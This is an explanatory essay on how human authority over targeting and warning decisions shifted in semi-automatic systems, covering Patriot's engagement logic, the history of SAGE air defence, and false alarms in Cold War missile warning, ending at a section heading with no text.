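# How human authority eroded inside semi-automatic command and control systems

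## Who decides in a semi-automatic weapon system

In a semi-automatic weapon system, a computer finds, follows and ranks targets and prepares the shot, but nothing fires until a person authorises it. Armed forces have organised air defence this way since the 1950s. Variants later appeared in missile warning, on warships, in software that proposes targets and, most recently, in human-supervised AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work with real effects. The rules for these systems nearly always leave the decision with a person, but that person may no longer be able to make it in any useful sense. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, surveyed 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had eroded human control over specific targeting decisions. A rival view is that control moved to other people, earlier in the process.

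Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, illustrates the dispute. It was designed to engage aircraft, and later versions can also engage ballistic and cruise missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A battery, the basic firing unit, has one radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter with two operator consoles. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for crews, describes the shelter as the battery's only manned station during an air battle. One operator starts and monitors engagements. The other makes sure that the battery does not shoot at friendly aircraft. Up to six batteries work under a battalion control centre, which has similar consoles but no radar of its own. The details that follow date from 1987, and the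 software has changed since.

### One engagement from detection to abort

The computer does almost all of the detection, steering the radar beam through an assigned sector of sky to search for objects. Operators can narrow the sector or switch the radar off, but the Army advised them not to change the sector because any change could only reduce coverage.

Once the radar holds an object steadily, the computer opens a track, which is a running record with a number, a position, a speed and, later, an identity. From then on, the operators and the computer work with the track, and nobody in the shelter can see the aircraft itself. The battalion's computer compares tracks from its batteries and tries to merge those that describe the same object. An operator can delete a track, though the radar will probably find the object again. When the battalion's file is full, the software discards the least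 threatening tracks without any human action.

Identification is harder. The best-known tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail, a pilot can set it wrongly, and an airliner carries no military code. The Army manual *FM 44-46* covers a simple interrogator that challenges first in Mode 4, a military mode, and then in Mode 3. If it gets a wrong answer or no answer in both, it produces a string of short beeps, which mean "unknown", not "hostile".

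Patriot's software uses IFF as one of several clues. In the automatic identification mode, which the U.S. Army preferred to manual identification, the computer adds points for signs that an object is friendly and subtracts points for signs that it is hostile. The score depends on where the object is, how fast it flies, how it answers IFF and whether it emits jamming signals. Every few seconds the computer converts the total into a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. An operator can overrule most labels. The crew in the shelter can choose among three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the values themselves.

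Whether a crew may fire at a track labelled hostile depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and at what it may fire. In air defence these include a weapons control status. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence, defines three levels. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets that meet the rules' criteria for hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The 1987 software applied the same scheme to automatic fire. It could engage unknown tracks only in a weapons-free area, hostile tracks in a free or tight area, and nothing in a hold area.

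The computer then ranks the eligible tracks by what they threaten. Before the battle the unit enters a list of places to defend, each with a priority from 1 to 8. For every threatening track the software computes a deadline:

time to last launch = time until the target reaches the defended place − flight time of the missile

If a bomber is 70 seconds from an airfield and the missile needs 45 seconds to meet it, the crew has 25 seconds to launch in time to protect the airfield. The software queues the tracks mainly by the priority of the threatened place, and moves those with under ten seconds left up within their priority group. It recalculates the queue every second, but the battery operator's screen keeps the old order, with a blinking track number as a warning, until the operator presses a switch to refresh it.

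The battalion's computer begins weapon assignment by recommending the battery with the best chance of a hit, before anyone authorises anything. After the human decision, the battery's own computer completes the assignment by picking the launcher and scheduling the radar guidance.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator authorises an engagement by selecting a track and pressing a switch marked ENGAGE. If the battalion directs the shot, an officer there presses a switch first and an alert appears on the battery operator's console. The battery operator then acknowledges the alert and presses ENGAGE. The software rejects the command in some cases, such as when the track's identity or the weapons control status rules out the target.

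Before launch, the computer repeats the eligibility check and sends a last identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the software skips the challenge and the launch goes ahead.

A person can still intervene after a missile is launched, but the effect depends on which order is given. In the U.S. Army's 2020 terms, "hold fire" stops the firing and requires the crew to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" prevents automatic fire at one target and also lets missiles in flight continue. The 1987 manual also describes a switch that turns off the radar, which destroys every missile the battery has in flight and makes the battery lose all its tracks.

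### A crew that freezes for a minute

Patriot also has an automatic mode. Detection, tracking, identification and ranking can run as they do in semi-automatic mode, but the system fires unless a person stops it, rather than firing only when a person acts.

Suppose a track labeled hostile enters the queue and the crew, confused or overloaded, does nothing for 60 seconds. An intercept becomes possible after 10 seconds, and the last useful moment to launch comes after 45. In automatic mode, a target must also stay in the queue for a minimum period, the "operator override time", before the computer may engage it. The unit could set this period anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and in this example it is 20.

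| Seconds | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Track enters the queue | Track enters the queue |
| 10 | Launch is possible; the system waits for ENGAGE | Launch is possible; only the override time delays it |
| 20 | The system still waits | Final checks, then the missile leaves |
| 45 | Last useful moment to launch passes | The engagement is under way or over |
| 60 | Crew recovers, too late to protect the target | Crew recovers, probably too late to abort |

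A crew that freezes in semi-automatic mode loses the airfield if the track is a real bomber. In automatic mode, the same inaction leads to the loss of a friendly pilot if the aircraft has the wrong label. Whoever sets the mode therefore chooses, before the track appears, which of these errors the crew's inaction can lead to. Even the longest override time guarantees the crew only 30 seconds, half the time it needed.

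In the usual shorthand, a person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and may intervene. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, uses the terms this way in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and counts semi-automatic Patriot as an in-the-loop system. Bode and Watts draw the line elsewhere, using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The scale runs from people who deliberate about each target to programs that attack with no human involvement. At the middle level, a program selects a target and a person must approve it. Bode and Watts call even this on-the-loop, because the person only reacts to the machine's choice. They add that at machine speed such approval can become a time-limited veto.

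This claim goes too far as a description of the mechanism, at least for Patriot. In automatic mode the missile launches unless the operator vetoes it, while in semi-automatic mode it launches only if the operator approves. But the claim may well be right about the operator's thinking. An operator who has a few seconds to accept or reject each of the machine's proposals, and accepts nearly all of them, is doing much the same job in either mode.

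### Why designers automated at all

An automatic mode puts friendly pilots at risk, and speed is part of the justification for it. According to Bode and Watts, gunners began to have less time to calculate where to aim between the world wars, as aircraft became faster. During the Second World War, gunsights that corrected the aim automatically helped, though the gunner still followed the target by hand. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then cut the time again. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in a minute. Ballistic missiles leave even less time, and Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automation, considers engagements against them too complex and too short for direct human participation.

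An attacker can also try to saturate a defence by sending more aircraft or missiles at once than it can handle. The U.S. Army expects enemies to do this, and to mix weapons that arrive from different directions and heights at nearly the same moment. A crew that might manage the deadline calculation for one bomber cannot repeat it every second for a whole queue of targets while also allocating launchers and guidance time. Hawley warns that operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, and that people can trust automation too little as well as too much.

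It is less clear how far this reasoning supports routine use of the automatic mode, and the record of Army policy is inconsistent. Hawley recalls that official guidance ruled the mode out when Patriot entered service in 1984. The U.S. Army's manual of February 1987 calls it the preferred mode, because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. The guidance may have changed in those three years. Hawley also remembers that some in the Army favoured automatic operation while the system was being developed. The early studies he worked on supported the opposite view, that the software was too brittle (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) for automatic operation against conventional air threats.

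### Authority on paper and in practice

The U.S. Army defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act, or command", but a person can have one without the other. Nominal authority is the right, under doctrine, rules or law, to make or stop a decision. Effective authority is the power to change the outcome in practice. The operator at a Patriot console has nominal authority in both modes. Effective authority requires information, time, skill, a working control and freedom to refuse, and the lack of any one of these can be enough to defeat it.

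Information means an accurate picture of what is out there and what the system is doing. The queue that goes stale until someone refreshes it is a small failure of information. The 1987 design had a larger one. When a battery narrowed its radar search, the battalion's map of the sky still showed the full sector. Unless a separate alert or status page showed the change, an officer at the battalion could look at empty airspace on the map without knowing that nobody was searching it.

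The crew needs enough time to judge, not only to react. The deadline in the queue limits how much time they have, and the system's mode determines what happens if they miss that deadline.

Hawley stresses the condition of skill most. American policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons but has never clearly defined it, and in his experience developers and users thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. He argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in, because the crew has no basis for disagreeing with the computer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence, makes the crew even less likely to disagree.

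A working control must act on the right thing, in time, and without unacceptable side effects. The radar switch does stop a missile, but a crew that uses it under attack loses its view of every other target. Hawley similarly complained that the automatic mode offered few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic without taking over or shutting the system down.

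Freedom to refuse depends on the operator's position in a hierarchy. When the battalion orders a shot, the battery operator can physically leave the ENGAGE switch alone but is under orders to press it. Conversely, under centralised control a battery needs permission from a higher level to fire, however sure its crew is. Bode and Watts do not include freedom to refuse among their requirements. They require that operators understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, can scrutinise the machine's choices, and can abort. These overlap with the first four conditions here, but an operator can meet all of Bode and Watts's requirements and still obey an order to fire at a track that looks wrong.

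### The case that authority moved

One could accept all this and still argue that human authority moved rather than shrank. It went to the engineers who set the point values, the staff who drew the corridors and listed the places to defend, the commander who chose the mode and the override time, and the headquarters that drafted the rules. Military sources support much of this. The U.S. Army writes that rules of engagement let the area air defence commander keep control of the air battle by "prescribing the exact conditions" for engagements. These decisions can also be better than an operator's. A planner who places a weapons-hold zone around a refuelling area has hours to think and can protect every friendly aircraft inside it from automatic fire.

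Bode and Watts accept that people exercise control through a weapon's design and through limits on its use, but they consider control at the moment of firing decisive and hold that the other two should not outweigh it. Diplomats and lawyers still disagree about how much of each kind of control the proposed standard of "meaningful human control" would require.

The weakness of the rival reading is that designers and commanders decide about kinds of object, but errors happen to particular ones. For example, the 2020 field manual includes failure to return the proper friendly IFF code among its possible hostile criteria. A commander who adopts that criterion on its own has decided, before anyone takes off, that every crew in the theatre will treat a silent aircraft as hostile instead of unknown. That is a real exercise of human authority, and it may be sensible in a war where nearly every silent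 aircraft is an enemy. But only someone looking at the track can allow for a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, and only if the five conditions hold.

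## SAGE: dividing air defence between people and a computer, 1951 to 1963

Thirty years before Patriot entered service, the U.S. Air Force was working out a similar split between operators and a computer. Its system, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), was a network of radars, telephone lines and enormous computers that watched for Soviet bombers over the United States and part of Canada. The first sector began operating in June 1958, and contractors finished the last centre in 1963. SAGE never faced an attack, so evidence of how its crews would have performed comes from manuals, exercises and the memories of people who built or staffed it.

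### Too many reports for people to combine

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then visited an American radar station and found wartime equipment and barely trained operators, according to Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT laboratory that grew out of his concern. A committee led by Valley concluded that air defence was weakest at low altitude. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber could fly the last tenth of its route beneath the beams. The only remedy was to place many radars close together, which meant somebody had to combine their reports.

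In the existing system people did that work by hand, with methods that had hardly changed since the Second World War. If a report on a bomber flying at 250 metres per second took five minutes to reach the map, it was 75 kilometres out of date. The historian Paul Edwards described an extreme case in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a lecture transcript from the Computer Museum History Center. At its peak the Ground Observer Corps had 305,000 volunteers who watched the sky with binoculars and telephoned the nearest air base. Commanders ignored them, partly because the bombers would have arrived before anyone could verify a sighting. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, a once-secret history for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, cites estimates that even the new radar network under construction in late 1950 would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking force.

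### The automation debate, 1951 to 1953

Valley proposed sending radar data by telephone line to a central digital computer. In September 1950 his group tested the idea with one radar and one aircraft. The radar data went to Whirlwind, an experimental MIT computer, which showed the aircraft's position on its screen. A larger study, Project Charles, endorsed the idea in August 1951, though its director warned the Air Force not to expect an invention comparable with radar.

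Few of the objections concerned human judgement. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence which stopped a quarter of the attackers was already highly capable. He warned that spending money to improve it might weaken the bomber force, which he considered the country's best protection. The Treasury secretary and the budget director opposed the expense. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran the Air Defense Command and would have to use the system, thought MIT's design was too far in the future. He preferred a University of Michigan proposal based on a British system of electronic displays for human controllers.

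The Michigan design would have left control of the air battle with about 25 direction centres, while MIT's would have placed it in fewer than ten higher control centres. The Air Force dropped the Michigan design in May 1953, and the general in charge of research told Chidlaw that this was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". In August news came of a Soviet thermonuclear test, and in October the National Security Council approved automated data handling as part of a five-year programme that it estimated would cost $20 billion. In McMullen's account of the debate, nobody argues about whether a computer should be able to order an attack.

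The name SAGE dates from 1954. In *Sage*, a description given to visitors to the centres from about 1957, Everett, Zraket and Bennington explain what "semi-automatic" meant in practice. (Robert Everett, one of the system's architects, later sat on a task force on Patriot.) The computer handled the data. People relayed messages by telephone, recognised patterns that "our present computers" were slower to find, and made tactical judgements, mainly about identifying aircraft and committing weapons. This reads more like an assessment of 1950s computers than a principle about who should decide. Edwards also told the Computer Museum History Center audience that the designers had considered launches without human intervention.

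### One track through a direction centre

A direction centre was a windowless concrete blockhouse that ran the air defence of one sector. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked there, most of them at consoles wired to the AN/FSQ-7, an IBM machine with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. The AN/FSQ-7 consisted of two identical computers, so one could take over if the other failed.

Data was first selected at the long-range radar site, before it reached the direction centre. A device there examined 16 successive radar sweeps at a time, used statistics to estimate where an echo began and ended, and sent the position of the echo's centre down a telephone line. The computer in the direction centre placed the reports from all radars on one map, matched them with the aircraft it was already following, and stored a position and velocity for each aircraft. It redrew the displays every two and a half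 seconds.

Tracking operators watched these displays and could intervene with a light gun, a light sensor with a pistol grip. An operator pointed it at a symbol on the screen and pulled the trigger to tell the computer which object the next command concerned. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* mentions that operators used it to request information about an object and to give an aircraft an identification number.

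The program had narrowed human choice most in the next step, identification. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a manual for the machine, lists three methods. An aircraft that answered the identification friend or foe challenge needed no further attention. Aircraft arriving over the coast had to keep to set corridors and give prearranged check words or perform prearranged manoeuvres. For other flights, the computer continuously compared radar tracks with filed flight plans, counted each departure from the assigned course and alerted the staff.

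The identification staff mostly judged aircraft that the automatic checks had failed to explain. This saved them from looking at every airliner in the sector. They would still have been alerted to an airliner well off course, but might never have been alerted to a bomber that could imitate a friendly reply. Everett and colleagues rightly count identification among the human judgements, but rules written beforehand determined which aircraft the staff were asked to judge.

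An Air Force film that opened the 1998 lecture follows a track labelled A-137. After the identification staff declared it hostile, two senior officers assessed the threat and gave the track to a weapons director. The weapons director chose to send fighters and passed control to an intercept director. According to Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, a launch always required both directors. The computer showed the available weapons and the predicted interception points. It could also reject an operator's command and display the reason on a small second screen.

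The computer then worked out a course for the fighters, though early versions of the program ignored the room an aircraft needs to turn. At first controllers read the instructions to the pilot by radio, and later a data link displayed them in the cockpit. The pilot still flew the aircraft, and in the film the fighters lock on to the target and fire, so one more person stood between the direction centre and the attack. A pilot who got close enough could also look at the target.

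The crew at the consoles could not change the program's rules. James Wong, who led a programming team at the first site, recalled that programmers there could run an emergency fix but could not alter the master tape. They sent their corrections to the central programming staff, who included them in the next version, and Earnest remembered many months passing between versions. *SAGE System*, an undated summary of the software, says the program "controls the complex decision making process" of air defence. That is fairly accurate for the steps before the decision to fire, but it overstates the program's control over that decision, which took two people.

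### Bomarc and the launch command that nobody sent

SAGE could also send Bomarc, a missile that could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. When the direction centre sent a launch command, the shelter roof rolled back and the missile rose to vertical. If it had received a full set of guidance instructions by then, it launched, cruised to the target area at high altitude, found the bomber with its own radar and dived at it. Because there was no pilot to check the target again, the last human judgement was made at the console.

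Earnest had to satisfy a government board that equipment failure was extremely unlikely to launch a nuclear Bomarc missile, and that one deranged person could not launch it alone. In *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989), he describes two faults that his group found in the launch controls. One involved a switch that engineers set to "test" so they could check a missile's electronics with simulated launch commands. If they turned it back to "operate" without resetting each missile, every missile they had tested would rise and launch.

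The other fault involved the two telephone lines that carried launch commands to the missile site. If the first line failed, a box at the site switched to the second. If both failed, the box amplified the noise on the dead line and converted it into a stream of random digits. The group calculated that this would produce something resembling a fire command in a little over two minutes on average. The missile would rise but almost certainly not launch, because the noise was very unlikely to supply the guidance instructions as well. Earnest says that about two weeks after he reported this, both lines failed at a site in Maryland, and a missile rose, began its launch sequence and aborted.

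Earnest wrote this down three decades later, though he gave much the same account in 1998. If he is right, the two-person requirement governed only actions at the consoles, and a fault beyond them could bypass both people. In his account, an engineering requirement for more data kept the missile on the ground.

### The Army's gunners lose control of their targets

The sharpest fight over authority in SAGE was between the Army and the Air Force, rather than between people and the computer. The Army's antiaircraft batteries defended cities and bases, and Air Force interceptors chasing a bomber might fly into their range. Interceptor crews suspected the gunners of shooting at anything airborne. When the Air Force proposed that SAGE assign targets directly to individual batteries, Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded them, refused.

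Mickelsen argued in December 1955 that an enemy could jam the radars or cut the communications, and that batteries used to central assignment would then have no adequate way to divide targets among themselves. He wanted the Air Force's early warning and target information, but not its "detailed control". General Earle Partridge, who headed the joint command over all continental air defence, replied that the country might never have enough firepower and should not waste any. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE complete control over air defence weapons, but let the Army keep its own control system, Missile Master, to relay the orders.

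This took authority away from battery commanders, at least on paper. They had chosen their own targets, but would now receive them from a direction centre many kilometres away. The authority went to other officers, who had a wider view and could see where friendly fighters were. Mickelsen objected that these officers would lose that view just when they needed it.

### Simulated raids and the jamming dispute

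Crews trained largely on simulated attacks, using radar data that the computer read from magnetic tape. The computer also recorded each exercise so that staff could analyse it afterwards. The Air Force gave the programming work to the RAND Corporation partly because RAND had already built a training system for the manual air defence network. Wright (2015), in *Jamming comments*, remembers playing war games "day after day". Some exercises also used real aircraft, called fakers, which flew as the enemy and jammed the radars.

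Practice on this scale should have made crews quick and familiar with their consoles, but it may not have taught them when to distrust the computer. Earnest told an audience at the Computer Museum History Center that the organisers "carefully programmed" the exercises so that the system would not break down, and Edwards said that people had fudged many of the tests. If so, the crews were practising with a computer that was working properly. Neither speaker gave details of a particular exercise.

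In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the first SAGE computers had too little memory to follow the required number of aircraft. McMullen gives the requirement as 100 simultaneous tracks in one passage and 400 in another, and says the early machines could manage about 100. Some Air Force officials wanted to prove the first centres before paying for the rest. Partridge opposed any delay, arguing that even a degraded SAGE was a vast improvement on the manual system.

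Earnest thought SAGE worked only in peacetime. His main complaint was jamming, which fills a radar's receiver with noise. A jammed radar can still give the rough direction of the noise but not the distance to its source, and without distances the tracking programs would have failed. In his first week, he asked a radar specialist at Lincoln Laboratory what happened under jamming, and the specialist replied, "we shut down". Earnest also objected that the Pentagon had refused to put the centres underground, and that the Air Defense Command had placed many of them on bomber bases, which the Soviet Union would attack first.

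The defenders answer that he was looking in the wrong place, because the work against jamming happened at the radar sites, before any data reached the computer. Several radar veterans explain this in Casteel, Mitchell and colleagues' *Comments on SAGE Jamming Resistance*, an undated collection of messages. Operators at the sites changed frequencies and receiver settings on the advice of an electronic warfare officer at the direction centre. Later radars used widely spread frequencies, which made it harder to jam neighbouring sites at once.

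As a last resort, a separate section tracked jammers by the noise they emitted. Each radar gave a line towards a jammer, and the section looked for the aircraft where lines from different radars crossed. This worked well for one aircraft, but with three jammers and two radars there could be nine crossings, only three of them real. Discarding the rest took further radars or a good deal of judgement.

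The veterans concede several weaknesses. David Casteel, a former radar and computer maintenance officer, says that the older radars had few protections, and that he had heard some sites switched off or ignored the better features of the newer ones. A contributor from the civil aviation agency, which shared many of the radars, denies this. William Mitchell, a former jamming specialist, says that a station could occasionally become saturated, and that others then covered its area.

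Neither side offers results from a test under heavy jamming. They may disagree partly because Earnest left in 1960, while the veterans' best evidence concerns equipment and procedures of the 1960s. Earnest acknowledges that the Air Force later applied "Band-aids". His criticism looks strong for the first centres, and Mickelsen had made much the same point before any of them opened, though he had a rival system to protect.

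*Effectiveness Controversy*, a page on the dispute by a critic of Earnest, suggests that one reason was that an automatic device had replaced the person who read the radar screen. A skilled person could sometimes pick out an aircraft through the interference. The veterans' accounts suggest that the Air Force still had some of this skill, but that people now used it to adjust the equipment that fed the computer rather than to read the screen.

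### Permission to use nuclear weapons

Presidents also first gave up exclusive control over nuclear weapons in air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, MIT's president, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against bombers, since a large blast makes up for poor aim. The panel also wanted the military to have advance permission to use them, because a raid would leave so little time. President Eisenhower granted it on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

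*Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 White House analysis, records that the authorisation covered the United States, its territories and its coastal identification zones under specified conditions, along with at least one further item that remains classified. Partridge described it more loosely to a magazine in September 1957, saying the president had approved the use of any available weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

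According to Partridge, the permission depended on whether an aircraft was hostile. Once SAGE was running, the identification staff judged this for tracks that the program had failed to match. Commanders, not the computer, still decided whether to use a nuclear weapon. But a mistaken label now mattered far more, and Washington might not have time to correct it.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took back some of this authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff restricted air defence around Florida to conventional weapons, unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, protested that most units with Nike-Hercules, the Army's main antiaircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. A general on the Army staff checked and found that this was largely true, with two such warheads at each of 34 sites. The battalion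 that the Army sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, but most batteries elsewhere would have had almost nothing to fire if ordered to fight without nuclear weapons.

### Edwards against the official histories

In the 1998 lecture Edwards argued that SAGE was more a political and cultural project than a working defence. Scientists and engineers pushed it through against resistance from senior Air Force officers, who expected to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground. In his view it probably would not have worked, and missiles had made it almost obsolete by the time it was finished. It still succeeded in building up the computer industry, converting the Air Force to computers and spreading the belief that nuclear war had a technical solution. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force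 began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE.

The official histories support much of this. Lincoln Laboratory credits Valley with the initiative, and McMullen documents the resistance at the top. But McMullen also shows that Edwards's picture of a reluctant Air Force is too simple. The Air Defense Command wanted a better system throughout, argued mainly about which one, and by 1956 was fighting its own headquarters to get SAGE sooner. McMullen offers little evidence for either side on whether SAGE would have worked, because his history ends in 1958 and measures progress in buildings, computers and completion dates.

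SAGE shifted authority among people, and neither account supports the idea that the computer simply took over from them. Battery commanders lost authority to direction centres, and the president shared nuclear authority with air defence commanders. Programmers gained a kind of authority that had hardly existed before, because they wrote the rules that determined which aircraft a person would examine and which commands the computer would accept. The weapons director, who could see a whole sector and send a fighter or a missile anywhere in it, probably gained the most.

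SAGE is therefore better described as reorganising human authority than reducing it, at least in peacetime. Whether that would have been true under attack depends on the jamming dispute. A weapons director with a blank or misleading screen would have kept the right to decide but lost most of the information needed to do so, while the gunners who could have acted on their own waited for orders. No bomber raid ever tested this, and by 1963 the Air Force faced the harder problem of detecting missiles, which it could warn of but not shoot down.

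## False alarms in American and Soviet missile warning, 1960 to 1995

A SAGE controller who saw a suspicious aircraft could send a fighter to look at it. The crews who began watching for missiles in 1960 could not inspect a suspected missile this way. They could only warn a leader, who would have to decide whether to fire back, perhaps before the first warhead landed.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead arrives. Supporters argue that a country that waits could lose the missiles in its silos, since an attacker knows where they are, but critics object that the leader has only sensors and computers to go on. American war plans included a version of this option by the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a review of declassified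 files. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom the review cites, thought the option weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

### How a warning reached the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American system after it failed twice in one week in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system detected missiles in stages. Infrared sensors on satellites picked up the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Within minutes, radars on the American coasts would detect any missiles fired from submarines. Several minutes later, radars much further north would detect intercontinental missiles, which took about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union.

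Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so something that imitates one will not usually imitate the other. Hart and Goldwater call the use of both a fundamental part of the design, because it let officers check ambiguous data.

The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for air defence and missile warning, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command in Nebraska controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and the newest coastal radars. Everything else went to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other three. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare two displays of submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and one by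 NORAD.

When something looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the posts assessed the data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. At the first indication of an attack, Strategic Air Command's duty controller could send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines without waiting for any of these conferences.

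Nearly all warnings stopped at the lowest level. From January 1979 to June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, on natural heat sources, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. They held another 147, roughly two a week, on possible threats to North America. Four cases went to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

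Real objects set off two of the four alarms. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarine crews fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the computer's range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Faults in NORAD's own equipment caused the other two alarms, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, counts a fifth, on 6 June 1980. That count is probably wrong, since a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm at a lower level than the other four.

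These totals leave out computer and communication errors that officers dismissed on sight. NORAD's spokesmen put those at two or three a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

David Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that the president would have perhaps ten of the 30 minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave less time. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, received a call about the rocket body at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

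### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The first of the northern radars stood at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had proposed the network in 1955, shelved it because of the cost, and revived it within weeks of the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a once-secret Air Defense Command study, the Air Force asked for 100 per cent reliability and for equipment that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects.

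Each scanning antenna at Thule was larger than a football field and stood on edge. It sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. As a missile rose through the lower fan and then the upper one, the computer would use the missile's position and speed to estimate its path and predict roughly where it would land. The plans also called for a second type of radar to follow suspicious objects and reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had delayed it. Thule therefore had only the scanning radars when it began limited operation on 1 October 1960.

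Four days later, the moon rose in front of the radars, and NORAD received a level five alarm, the highest at the time. The moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower radar fan to the upper one, far longer than a missile would have taken. The staff treated the alarm as false because the computer produced no impact predictions. Engineers later stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer.

Ray's account ends there and doesn't mention how long the alarm took to resolve, how many missiles were reported or any panic. Later versions are more dramatic. In Wright's, the signals indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", though Wright warns that sources conflict about what followed, with some describing a calm check and others a "sense of panic". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the radar reported dozens of missiles. Ray's version is better evidence because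 he cites Air Force histories and the contractor's final report, although an official historian had little reason to dwell on frightened officers.

The moon was the first unexpected cause of false alarms. Vehicles driving near the antennas also set them off, as did maintenance test equipment. Then satellites and their debris began to trigger both radar fans at once. Engineers had fixed all of these problems by the summer of 1961, but only after crews had encountered each one.

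Ray writes that the completed radars should detect 99 per cent of missile raids. That figure is easy to confuse with the chance that an alarm is genuine, which can be far lower.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on 1 quiet night in 1,000 it gives a false alarm. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In 100,000 nights, or about 274 years, there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An officer looking at an alarm should therefore think the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent:

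(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's. Both will give a false alarm on the same night only about once in a million nights. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 91 per cent:

(0.00001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.907

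If the second sensor stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The 91 per cent figure depends on the sensors being independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, the chance of attack when both report one is only about 9 per cent. If two screens show data from the same faulty computer, the second screen adds no information, and the chance stays at 1 per cent.

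The result also depends on the assumed chance of attack before any alarm, which no instrument can measure. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100. A single alarm from one sensor would then raise it to 91 per cent. The same false alarm would therefore be much harder to dismiss, even though the equipment was no more reliable.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

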